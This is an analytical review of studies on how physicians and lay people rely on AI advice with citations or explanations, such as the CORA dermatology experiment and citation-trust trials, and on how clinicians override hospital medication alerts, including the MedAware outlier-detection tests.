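The 64% might change if errors were rarer. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on highly accurate automation, and so become less able to notice when it fails. Many hospital alert systems have the opposite problem, alert fatigue. In the experiment, every correct alert concerned a prescription that the student should never have written. The students' behaviour is therefore a better guide to how doctors would use software that rarely interrupts and is usually right than to how they would use a system that shows them many borderline warnings a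 day.

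## Experiments on advice that comes with sources

In the main experiment on advice with sources, physicians made better decisions after seeing an AI system's answer and the passages it cited. But when the system's answer was wrong and a cited passage seemed to support it, most physicians who had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show whether the citations caused either result. Other experiments found that people trust advice more when it comes with sources, which helps only if the advice is reliable.

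### Physicians before and after seeing CORA's answer

Chanda and colleagues tested physicians with CORA, the dermatology RAG system described earlier. They ran it on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could install on its own computers.

The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after completing it. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and question banks, for a total of 736 decisions. The invitation included no warning that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

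Every question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, five at most, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

An LLM highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without information about which option CORA had chosen. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the sources' reputations would not influence how physicians judged the text.

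| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong alone** | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had always copied its answers. This is weak evidence for copying CORA in a clinic, because the experiment used only questions for which its search had found enough evidence.

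### Two ways to rely on advice well

Chanda and colleagues also calculated two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether the physicians relied on CORA appropriately.

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which physicians switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. They did so in 110 of 171 such decisions (64.3%).

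Relative self-reliance covers the decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these 48 decisions (64.6%).

Perfect reliance would give 100% on both rates, and always deferring to CORA would give 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The physicians clearly did not always defer to CORA.

The physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of these cases, but in the other six it had chosen the same correct option as the physician. The paper does not discuss these six cases. A passage may have made the physician doubt the answer, or the physician may have clicked the wrong option.

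Both rates look very different once the decisions are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | A passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted CORA's correct answer** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Resisted CORA's wrong answer** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

So when CORA was wrong but seemed to have support, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A similar mistake could happen with metformin if software advised starting the drug in the woman with an eGFR of 38 and quoted the label's statement that patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take it. The quotation is real and 38 is above 30, so a doctor who had correctly remembered the rule for 30 to 45 might start to doubt that rule.

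Apparent support was still a useful sign that CORA was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw support, compared with 65.8% when fewer did.

Deferring to advice that seemed supported was also reasonable on average. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where a passage seemed to support its answer. It was also right in 50 of the 75 cases without such a passage, but physicians adopted its answer in only 17 of those 50. Physicians in this experiment lost more accuracy by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right, and gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice.

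A source could truly have supported a wrong answer from CORA, although Chanda and colleagues say none could. A multiple-choice exam asks for the single best option, and a passage can correctly recommend a treatment that is only second best for the patient in the question. Some of the 15 physicians may therefore have read the passage accurately and still chosen the wrong answer.

### An illustration: when would supportive citations help?

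The rates in the table allow a rough calculation of when supportive-looking citations would do more good than harm. This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the study, because it assumes the appearance of support caused the whole difference between the two columns.

Call a disagreement useful if the software is right and the doctor is wrong, and harmful if the doctor is right and the software is wrong. In every 100 useful disagreements, a passage that seems supportive would lead to about 43 more corrections (77 instead of 34). In every 100 harmful ones, it would lead to about 57 more lost answers (65 instead of 8). The gains and losses balance when

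useful disagreements ÷ harmful disagreements = 57 ÷ 43 ≈ 1.3.

The study had 171 useful disagreements and 48 harmful ones, a ratio of 3.6. If no passage had seemed supportive in any of these cases, the physicians would have corrected about 58 answers and lost four correct ones. If a passage had always seemed supportive, they would have corrected about 131 and lost 31. The second outcome is better by a net 46 decisions.

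This gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and correcting a wrong one. A hospital might consider it worse for software to lead a doctor away from the right treatment than to miss a chance to correct the doctor. In this study, a lost answer would have to count about 2.7 times as much as a corrected one before supportive-looking citations did net harm.

The ratio of useful to harmful disagreements depends on who is more accurate. Useful disagreements minus harmful ones equals the number of extra questions the software gets right, which was 123 here (644 minus 521). If a doctor and the software are equally accurate, the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. With 100 of each, supportive-looking citations would produce 43 more corrections and 57 more lost answers, so the doctor would do worse. The same citations could therefore help a junior doctor but harm a specialist using the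 same software.

### Why the citations may not be the cause

The physicians decided for themselves whether a passage seemed supportive, and the researchers did not assign support at random. A physician who was unsure of their first answer may have been more easily convinced by a passage and also more willing to change the answer. A confident expert may have dismissed the passage and kept their first answer. If so, confidence would explain much of the difference, and removing the passages might change little.

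The order of the steps adds to this problem, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. The researchers told them to judge support separately from whether the answer was right and repeated this above every rating. Even so, a physician who had already decided to accept the answer may have rated its passages generously. Some questions also had wrong options that were nearly right, and physicians might have wavered over those even without a passage.

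No group saw CORA's answers without citations. The 12-point gain in accuracy could therefore come from the answers alone, from the passages, or from having a second chance to think about the question. No group got guidelines or a search tool in place of CORA either, so the gain may be no larger than an ordinary reference would have produced.

Both percentages also come from few decisions. The 34.8% is based on 23 decisions (95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%) and the 92.0% on 25 (79.2% to 100%). The intervals don't overlap, so there is probably some difference, but its size is very uncertain. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they account for the same physician answering several questions but not for several physicians seeing the same question. If one misleading passage misled three physicians, their answers count as three separate decisions, so the 15 lost answers could come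 from only a handful of questions.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and their narrower conclusion is sound: participants were more likely to defer to advice that they thought was well supported. But their study doesn't establish their further claim that displaying citations made wrong answers look well founded, because they never tested answers without citations.

The physicians also had to rate every passage before they could continue. In ordinary work, doctors don't have to open a source, let alone assess it. The study is therefore better evidence about what physicians do after reading a cited passage than about what they do when an answer ends with a link.

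### Atomic fact-checking and trust

A larger randomised trial, reported by Adams, Marx and colleagues in May 2026, tested whether clinicians trust AI treatment recommendations more when they can check them claim by claim. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 each. In the atomic fact-checking version, each claim had a link to the guideline behind it.

The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, and the average rating rose by 0.94 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary. More traditional ways of explaining the advice increased trust by only 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations.

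This is strong evidence that clinicians like advice in this form. Whether their increased trust is a good thing depends on how much of the advice was right. If all the recommendations were correct, clinicians had been distrusting good advice, and the new format fixed much of that problem. If some were wrong and clinicians came to trust those more too, the format also made them easier to mislead. The abstract doesn't give separate trust figures for right and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell from the overall increase which of these happened.

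The question matters because atomic fact-checking missed many errors in the tests described earlier. A false claim that passes the check would appear in the same list as the true ones, with its own link to a guideline. Clinicians might notice the error if they read the linked text, but if they assume the link means the claim is correct, they might trust it more than if it had appeared within a paragraph.

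In a smaller study, trust rose along with accuracy. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) had 30 urologists assess ChatGPT's and UroBot's recommendations on ten cancer cases. UroBot is a urology chatbot that shows references and a preview of the source text. The urologists trusted UroBot more and rated its sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT.

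But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% compared with 50%). The urologists may have trusted it because its advice was better, because its sources were easier to check, or both. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or did not exist, which could put off a careful reader. The study therefore compared good citations with bad ones more than it compared citations with none.

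### Citations chosen at random

One experiment did assign citations at random, though its participants were members of the public. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online put ten questions of their own to a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly gave each participant answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer. Others saw citations taken from earlier participants' questions, so a reply about the distance to the moon might have linked to a page about cooking. The citations appeared as small numbers, and moving the mouse over one showed its web address.

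Citations increased people's trust in the answers, and five citations did not increase it more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but according to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust.

Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. This figure overstates how much they verified, because moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check. A participant could see that way that a link led to an unrelated website, but did not have to read the site.

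Random citations seem to raise ratings only when people don't check them. When participants checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also generally gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. This doesn't prove that checking reduces trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

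The experiment shows that a citation can increase trust even when it doesn't support the answer, at least among lay readers. It provides weaker evidence on whether that trust was misplaced, because participants chose their own questions, nobody scored the answers for accuracy, and GPT-4 probably answered many of the simpler questions correctly. Even the relevant citations were not the basis for GPT-4's answers, since they came from a search run after each answer was written.

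Doctors might do better than the public because they would recognise an irrelevant source. But a random link is a much cruder flaw than the usual one in medical AI, which is a real passage on the right subject that supports only part of the claim. Doctors could not detect that by glancing at the web address.

### Explanations and model disclosures

Some systems explain their advice instead of citing sources. An explanation can help a doctor who knows enough to judge it, but the software can also produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

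Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among lay participants, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

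The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience protects people better than medical knowledge alone.

This looks more reassuring than the CORA study, in which physicians lost about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that an explanation relies on knowledge the physician already has, while a textbook passage may contain information the physician lacks. The experiments also differed in their questions, participants and AI tools, so this is only a guess.

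Physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds, especially when it came with an explanation. Every physician in the CORA study answered alone first, so wrong advice may do more harm than it did there if a doctor asks an LLM for a diagnosis before forming an opinion. The metformin alert is closer to the CORA study in this respect, because it appears after the doctor has decided to order the drug.

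*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 medical students that included a group shown no explanations, which the CORA study lacked. Misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. The trial shows that bad explanations can harm accuracy more than good ones help it, though the result may not apply to experienced doctors because the students were novices.

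Explanations of AI diagnoses from medical images have a similar problem. Chanda and colleagues cite a study by Prinster and colleagues in which heatmaps led radiologists to defer to the AI more quickly, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. The heatmaps colour the areas of an image that influenced the AI. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several types of explanation. They gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box marking the relevant area, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested.

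General information about a model can have the same effect. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians trial results and a model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians considered the model more reliable after reading disclosures about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. The FDA recommends such disclosures, but in this experiment they seem to have increased physicians' trust more than their understanding.

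Explanations can help people catch an AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. People who saw an LLM's explanations followed 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates in the experiment. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone.

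LSAT questions may be unusually well suited to checking explanations, because everything a reader needs is on the page. A careful reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and find the flaw. A doctor reading an explanation of a metformin recommendation has to know the label's rule or look it up. Printing the rule beside the patient's eGFR would make the medical task more like the LSAT one. This is a reasonable argument for quoted passages, although the experiment didn't test them.

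### Redesigned medication alerts

Better presentation can reduce prescribing errors, at least in a simulation. *Applying human factors principles to alert design* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) compared the original medication alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with redesigned versions. Twenty prescribers worked through simulated cases with both. The median number of errors per prescriber fell from 4 with the original alerts to 2 with the new ones.

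This outcome is more useful than a trust rating because it measures what the prescribers decided. But the redesign changed several features of the alerts at once, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them helped. It is evidence that alert design matters, but only weak evidence that adding a source would produce the same benefit.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

To measure the effect of a citation, researchers would have to independently vary whether the advice is right and how well the cited text supports it. Chanda and colleagues propose testing eight combinations, pairing right and wrong recommendations with text that supports them, text that only matches the subject, text that contradicts them, or no text.

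The table applies the design to the woman with an eGFR of 38, assuming that she has never taken metformin and that the hospital follows the US label. The "other guideline" is invented.

| Text shown with the advice | Right advice: "Consider an alternative to metformin" | Wrong advice: "Start metformin" |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Advice alone | Advice alone |
| **Supports the advice** | The label's rule against starting between 30 and 45 | Another guideline that allows starting at 38 |
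| **Matches the subject only** | The label's section on contrast scans | The label's section on contrast scans |
| **Contradicts the advice** | Another guideline that allows starting at 38 | The label's rule against starting between 30 and 45 |

Each doctor would see a random selection of these combinations across many cases. Comparing the first two rows would show how much real support increases doctors' acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The third row would show whether doctors notice when a passage is about the right drug but doesn't support the advice. If they accept wrong advice as often with the section on contrast scans as with real support, they are responding to the presence of a citation and not to its content. The last row would show whether they read the passage at all, since anyone who did should question the advice.

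Researchers should score the doctor's final decision and record whether the doctor opened the source. Trust ratings could also be useful, but only if researchers report them separately for right and wrong advice.

Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. Ding and colleagues varied the citations but not whether the answers were right. *Show me the evidence* (2026) assigned 208 online workers to a fact-checking task with 12 combinations of conditions, including different kinds of explanation. All the workers could open the AI's evidence, so the experiment could not compare people with and without access to sources.

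The experiment would need far more wrong advice than the CORA study, which had a total of 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong. Suppose doctors resist wrong advice 65% of the time without a citation, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% with one. By the standard formula, they would need about 170 such decisions for each kind of text.

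If doctors working alone are right about 70% of the time, the experiment would need roughly 240 pieces of wrong advice for each of the four rows, or 960 altogether. If each doctor sees eight, that requires about 120 doctors, and somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. This is feasible, since Adams and colleagues recruited 356 clinicians.

Eight wrong recommendations out of 16 would be unrealistic, however, and doctors might soon stop believing any of them. With two out of 16, the experiment would be closer to the CORA study's error rate but would need about 480 doctors. The researchers would also have to decide whether doctors should answer alone before seeing the advice. Answering first lets the researchers calculate both reliance rates, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes doctors harder to mislead. One solution is to have half the doctors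 answer first and show the other half the advice immediately.

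## Hospital records of how clinicians respond to alerts

Hospital records show that clinicians override most medication alerts, in some places more than 95%. Experts who reviewed samples of these overrides judged many appropriate, but the share varied greatly between studies. The records rarely show whether the clinician checked anything before overriding, so they are poor evidence on how much a source would help.

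### What an alert log records

When an alert appears, the record system logs it. For the metformin alert, the log might include the time, the patient, the doctor, the order that triggered the alert, the button the doctor clicked and any reason the doctor chose from a menu. The log can't show whether the doctor read the alert or already knew that the patient's eGFR was 38.

A hospital's alert count depends on which events it includes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of records from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. The system generated about 51 million alert events, but 92.7% were passive messages or never appeared on a screen, and about 3.7 million interrupted someone.

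Excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, eleven of the roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent alert reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared about 303,000 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. According to a panel of Mayo experts, it appeared when a physician opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and the physician could do little except dismiss the alert.

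A useful alert can also look like a failure in the log. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, explained why it had appeared, linked to practice guidelines and offered ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 firings (59.6%) and postponed it in another 182. When they accepted a ready-made order, they then signed it only about a third of the time.

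But the alert was part of a randomised trial, and doctors who saw it ordered the recommended care more often than doctors who didn't (49.9% compared with 34.6%). Their patients' blood pressure also improved more. Some doctors probably dismissed the alert and placed the order later in the visit, after measuring the blood pressure again or talking to the patient.

Records of accepted alerts can mislead too. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed the ready-made drug order by mistake, and the patient pointed it out. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Ordering another painkiller counted as accepting the alert, but many of these orders came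 from standard bundles that already included an opioid, so the doctor would probably have ordered the opioid anyway.

### Where "49% to 96%" comes from

Articles on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers. The two numbers are the lowest and highest results in those papers, so they don't show what is typical. Massmann and colleagues still quoted the range in October 2025, when the evidence was at least 19 years old.

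Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reported almost the same range in a later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Across 23 studies published up to early 2019, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts.

More recent records suggest that clinicians' responses depend heavily on the type of alert. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed a year of drug-allergy alerts at a university hospital in Alabama. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers all medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals, and *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers drug-interaction alerts for hospital inpatients. The table compares these alerts with the kidney-disease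 and painkiller alerts.

| Type of alert | Setting | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | Alabama hospital, 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| All medication alerts | Two Saudi hospitals | 4,446,730 | 95% |
| Drug interaction | Hospital inpatients | 7,098 | 92% |
| Blood pressure in kidney disease | US primary care, 2021–22 | 1,243 | 59.6% |
| Painkillers and genes | Sanford Health, 2020–24 | 2,361 | 37.4% |

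The Alabama alerts were easy to dismiss. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. Many of the recorded reactions were nausea or vomiting, which are common side effects of opioids and usually not allergies. Each patient set off an average of 11 alerts.

The painkiller alerts used a genetic test result that the doctor might not have known about. They also removed the drug from the order by default, so accepting them took little effort.

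### When experts review the overrides

Reviewers have to read the patient's chart to find out whether an override was right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the researchers agreed on criteria for each type of alert, usually based on guidelines. Pharmacists, physicians or nurses then checked whether the clinician's reason met the criteria and matched the record. For example, if a doctor overrode a dose warning and explained that the patient had already tolerated that dose, the reviewers could look for evidence of this in the chart.

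The next table shows the lowest and highest results among the studies in the review that reported each type of alert separately.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

These ranges differ slightly from those in the review's abstract. The abstract gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, but one of the listed studies reported 12%.

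Clinicians were usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. Overrides of kidney alerts, such as the metformin warning, are more worrying. In two of the four studies that assessed these alerts, clinicians overrode 78% of them, and reviewers approved fewer than a third of those overrides. A 78% override rate would look better on a hospital dashboard than Alabama's 98.9%, but it may include many more mistakes.

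Some ranges are wide enough to suggest that the studies used very different standards. Reviewers judged 82% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate in one intensive care study and none appropriate in another, and doctors in two similar units are unlikely to differ that much.

Poly and colleagues describe agreement between reviewers as excellent, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This agreement shows only that two people applying the same criteria reached the same verdict. If the criteria treat "will monitor" as a good enough reason, both reviewers will accept it.

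*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. The researchers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as severe drops in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which makes it more troubling that nearly a third of the overrides were inappropriate. The rate may be lower among ordinary prescribers, however, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders.

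Few researchers have followed patients to see whether those at risk were harmed. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined adverse drug effects. The review lists an increase in these effects after inappropriate overrides in all five.

### The reasons clinicians record

Many systems ask for a reason before they let a clinician override an alert. Across Poly and colleagues' studies, the most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but the log does not record whether anyone monitored the patient afterwards.

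In 650 of the 742 overrides in the kidney-disease trial, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues take these reasons as a sign that doctors had read and understood the recommendation. That is plausible, but doctors had to choose from a menu of five options to close the alert, and these reasons were three of the five.

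The free-text comments are more informative because doctors wrote them in their own words. Some wrote that the patient had previously reacted badly to the recommended drug, had normal readings at home or was under a specialist's care. Others objected to the timing, including one who wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". That doctor needed to see the patient first, so a link to a guideline would not have helped.

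The override reasons clinicians pick from a menu are least reliable when many of the alerts they see are irrelevant. In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%). Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they could often predict a false alert and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. They reported that the allergy information was wrong in only about 0.5% of overrides, although 70% of the alerts were for a drug the patient had already received. In the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no documented reason.

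### Too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones?

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is that every alert takes some attention, and a busy clinician runs out of it. The other is that after enough useless alerts, clinicians come to expect the next one to be useless too. A hospital may have to remove some useful alerts if the main problem is the number of alerts, but it can keep all the useful ones if the main problem is irrelevance.

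Massmann and colleagues analyzed both the number of alerts and the patient's drug history. Overridden alerts came from patients with slightly more alerts on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors. Drug history had a large effect, with clinicians accepting 96.1% of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these painkillers, but only 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old.

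This supports the irrelevance explanation, because a warning seems less relevant when the patient has already taken the drug without trouble. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports the same pattern for drug interaction alerts. The odds that a clinician accepted an alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before.

The study by Massmann and colleagues is a weak test of the volume explanation, though, because it seems to have counted alerts about the same patient, while fatigue would depend on how many alerts the clinician had seen about all patients. A study by Bryant and colleagues, included in Poly and colleagues' review, is more useful. Physicians overrode about 95% of drug-interaction alerts even though they saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, and those who saw more did not override a significantly larger share. So overrides can be very common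 without overload, but we can infer little from this study about doctors who see fifty alerts a day.

The Alabama data also fit the idea that clinicians learn to expect useless alerts. Clinicians there overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. The gap would probably have been wider if they had weighed each alert separately. But some of the severe reactions may have been to a different drug from the one ordered, so we can't assume the overrides were wrong.

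The evidence points more towards irrelevance, but the two causes are hard to separate in hospital records because so many alerts are irrelevant. An alert can also seem irrelevant when it isn't. Long-term use of these painkillers at high doses can cause stomach bleeding, so a patient who has taken one for a year without trouble may still need the warning. Similarly, the woman's six years on metformin would not protect her if her kidneys got worse.

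### An illustration: 1,000 orders

Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts when dangerous orders are rare. The numbers here are invented to show how this works.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 medication orders are hazardous. The software has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of the hazardous orders, and 90% specificity, so it correctly leaves 90% of the safe orders alone. Then

true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

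false alerts = 990 × 0.10 = 99

The software fires 108 alerts, and about 8% of them are true. It also misses one hazardous order.

A doctor who overrode all 108 alerts without reading them would be right 99 times. Reviewers might therefore judge 92% of the overrides appropriate, even though the doctor had ignored every dangerous order the software caught. A high rate of appropriate overrides is good evidence that the alerts are poor, but it doesn't show that anyone checked them.

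Total checking time depends on the number of alerts and how long each one takes to check. Suppose a check takes one minute if the doctor has to look for the source and 15 seconds if the alert shows the relevant passage beside the patient's result. The second row of the table is for hypothetical software with higher specificity (99%) and the same sensitivity.

| Software | Alerts | Total time at one minute each | Total time at 15 seconds each |
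|---|---|---|---|
| 90% specificity | 108 | 108 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% specificity | About 19 | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |

Suppose the doctors placing these orders have 30 minutes between them for checking alerts. At one minute each, they can check 30 of the 108 alerts. If they choose at random, those 30 will include between two and three of the nine true alerts on average. They can check all 108 if each check takes 15 seconds. They can also check every alert at one minute each if the software has 99% specificity, because it will then produce fewer false alerts. Faster checking and fewer false alerts can therefore partly substitute for each other.

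Quoting a guideline in every alert would make alerts easier to check, but would not make the workload manageable when the volume is extreme. The two Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medications. At that rate, 1,000 orders would produce 3,230 alerts. Checking them would take about 54 hours at one minute each, or more than 13 hours at 15 seconds each.

These times are also based on the assumption that checking always leads to the right decision. But in the prescribing simulator described earlier, nearly half of the students who opened the relevant reference entry after a false alert still followed the alert.

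### Alerts with no guideline behind them

Some hospitals already use medication alerts that don't come from a guideline. MedAware, an Israeli company, sells software that looks for prescriptions that are very unusual for the kind of patient receiving them. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains that the software uses past records to estimate how likely a drug or dose is in a given context, and raises an alert when the probability is very small.

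For example, it might flag metformin for a patient with no sign of diabetes in the record. No passage in the drug label would show that this order is wrong, but the doctor can check the chart and may quickly realise the order was meant for someone else. An alert without a citation can therefore be easy to check if the mistake is obvious once pointed out.

Unlike guideline rules, this approach flags treatment for being unusual, so it may flag the right treatment for a patient with a rare disease and miss a common mistake. If doctors at a hospital had routinely continued metformin in patients with an eGFR below 30, software trained on their records might treat that as normal.

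Researchers first ran the software on old records. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (Schiff, Volk and colleagues, 2017) applied it to five years of data on 747,985 patients in Boston. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) applied it to outpatient data from two academic medical centres. Segal and colleagues then tested it live on one ward at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, and *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* summarises the counts. A second live test followed at Wolfson Medical Center, also in Israel.

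| Test | Alerts | Alerts judged valid or relevant | Orders changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, old records (2017) | Sample reviewed | About 75% | Not applicable |
| Two US centres, old outpatient records (2020) | 10,668 | 79.7% of a sample of 300 | Not applicable |
| Sheba, one ward, live | 282 (0.4% of prescriptions) | 85% | 135 prescriptions |
| Wolfson, live | 399 (1.6% of orders) | 72% | After 41% of alerts |

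The Sheba test lasted 16 months, so the ward received an alert about every other day. The 135 changed prescriptions equal 48% of the alerts, although Segal and colleagues report in their abstract that 43% of alerts led to changes. Both figures are far above the acceptance rates for most conventional medication alerts. In the 2020 study, the hospitals' existing software would not have produced 68.2% of the outlier alerts, which means many of them were also new information.

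*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, an account of work by health-care leaders, compares the software with Sheba's older rule-based alerts. It reports that the software produced almost 100 times fewer alerts, and that these were five times as clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

This is encouraging evidence that clinicians will act on advice that comes without a guideline if it is rare and usually relevant. It doesn't show that a source is unnecessary, because nobody compared the same alerts with and without one. The outlier alerts also flagged different mistakes from the rule-based alerts. Many at Sheba appeared after staff had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed, and news of a change may be more persuasive than a familiar warning.

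A changed order also does not prove that the change was right. At Sheba, the ward's own staff judged whether the alerts were valid, and they may have favoured alerts they had already acted on. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, classifies the Sheba test as a single-centre study of a restricted population, so the results may not apply to other hospitals or patients.

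The company's involvement is another reason for caution. Gidi Stein, MedAware's co-founder and chief executive (MedCity News, 2018), was an author of the Wolfson study and declared personal fees from the company. MedCity News also reported that Ronen Rozenblum, a co-investigator of the 2017 Boston study, praised the software in a MedAware press release. An independent trial would be more convincing, though these ties don't make the results wrong. Outsiders also have little chance to examine the method, because Segal and colleagues' report does not describe the machine-learning process. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* suggests that this omission was probably for commercial reasons.

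### How often do clinicians open the references?

A log could show how often clinicians open the source behind an alert, but the studies described here don't report it. The clearest example is the kidney-disease alert, which included links to practice guidelines. Samal and colleagues tracked overrides, postponements, orders, signatures and later cancellations, but their results don't include clicks on the links. Poly and colleagues collected data from 23 studies on how often clinicians overrode alerts, why, and whether the overrides were appropriate. Link use was not one of their outcomes.

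The closest evidence comes from the experiments described earlier. Medical students opened the drug handbook in most cases, but members of the public rarely checked a chatbot's citations. Neither group was treating patients, so practising doctors could check sources at a very different rate from either group.

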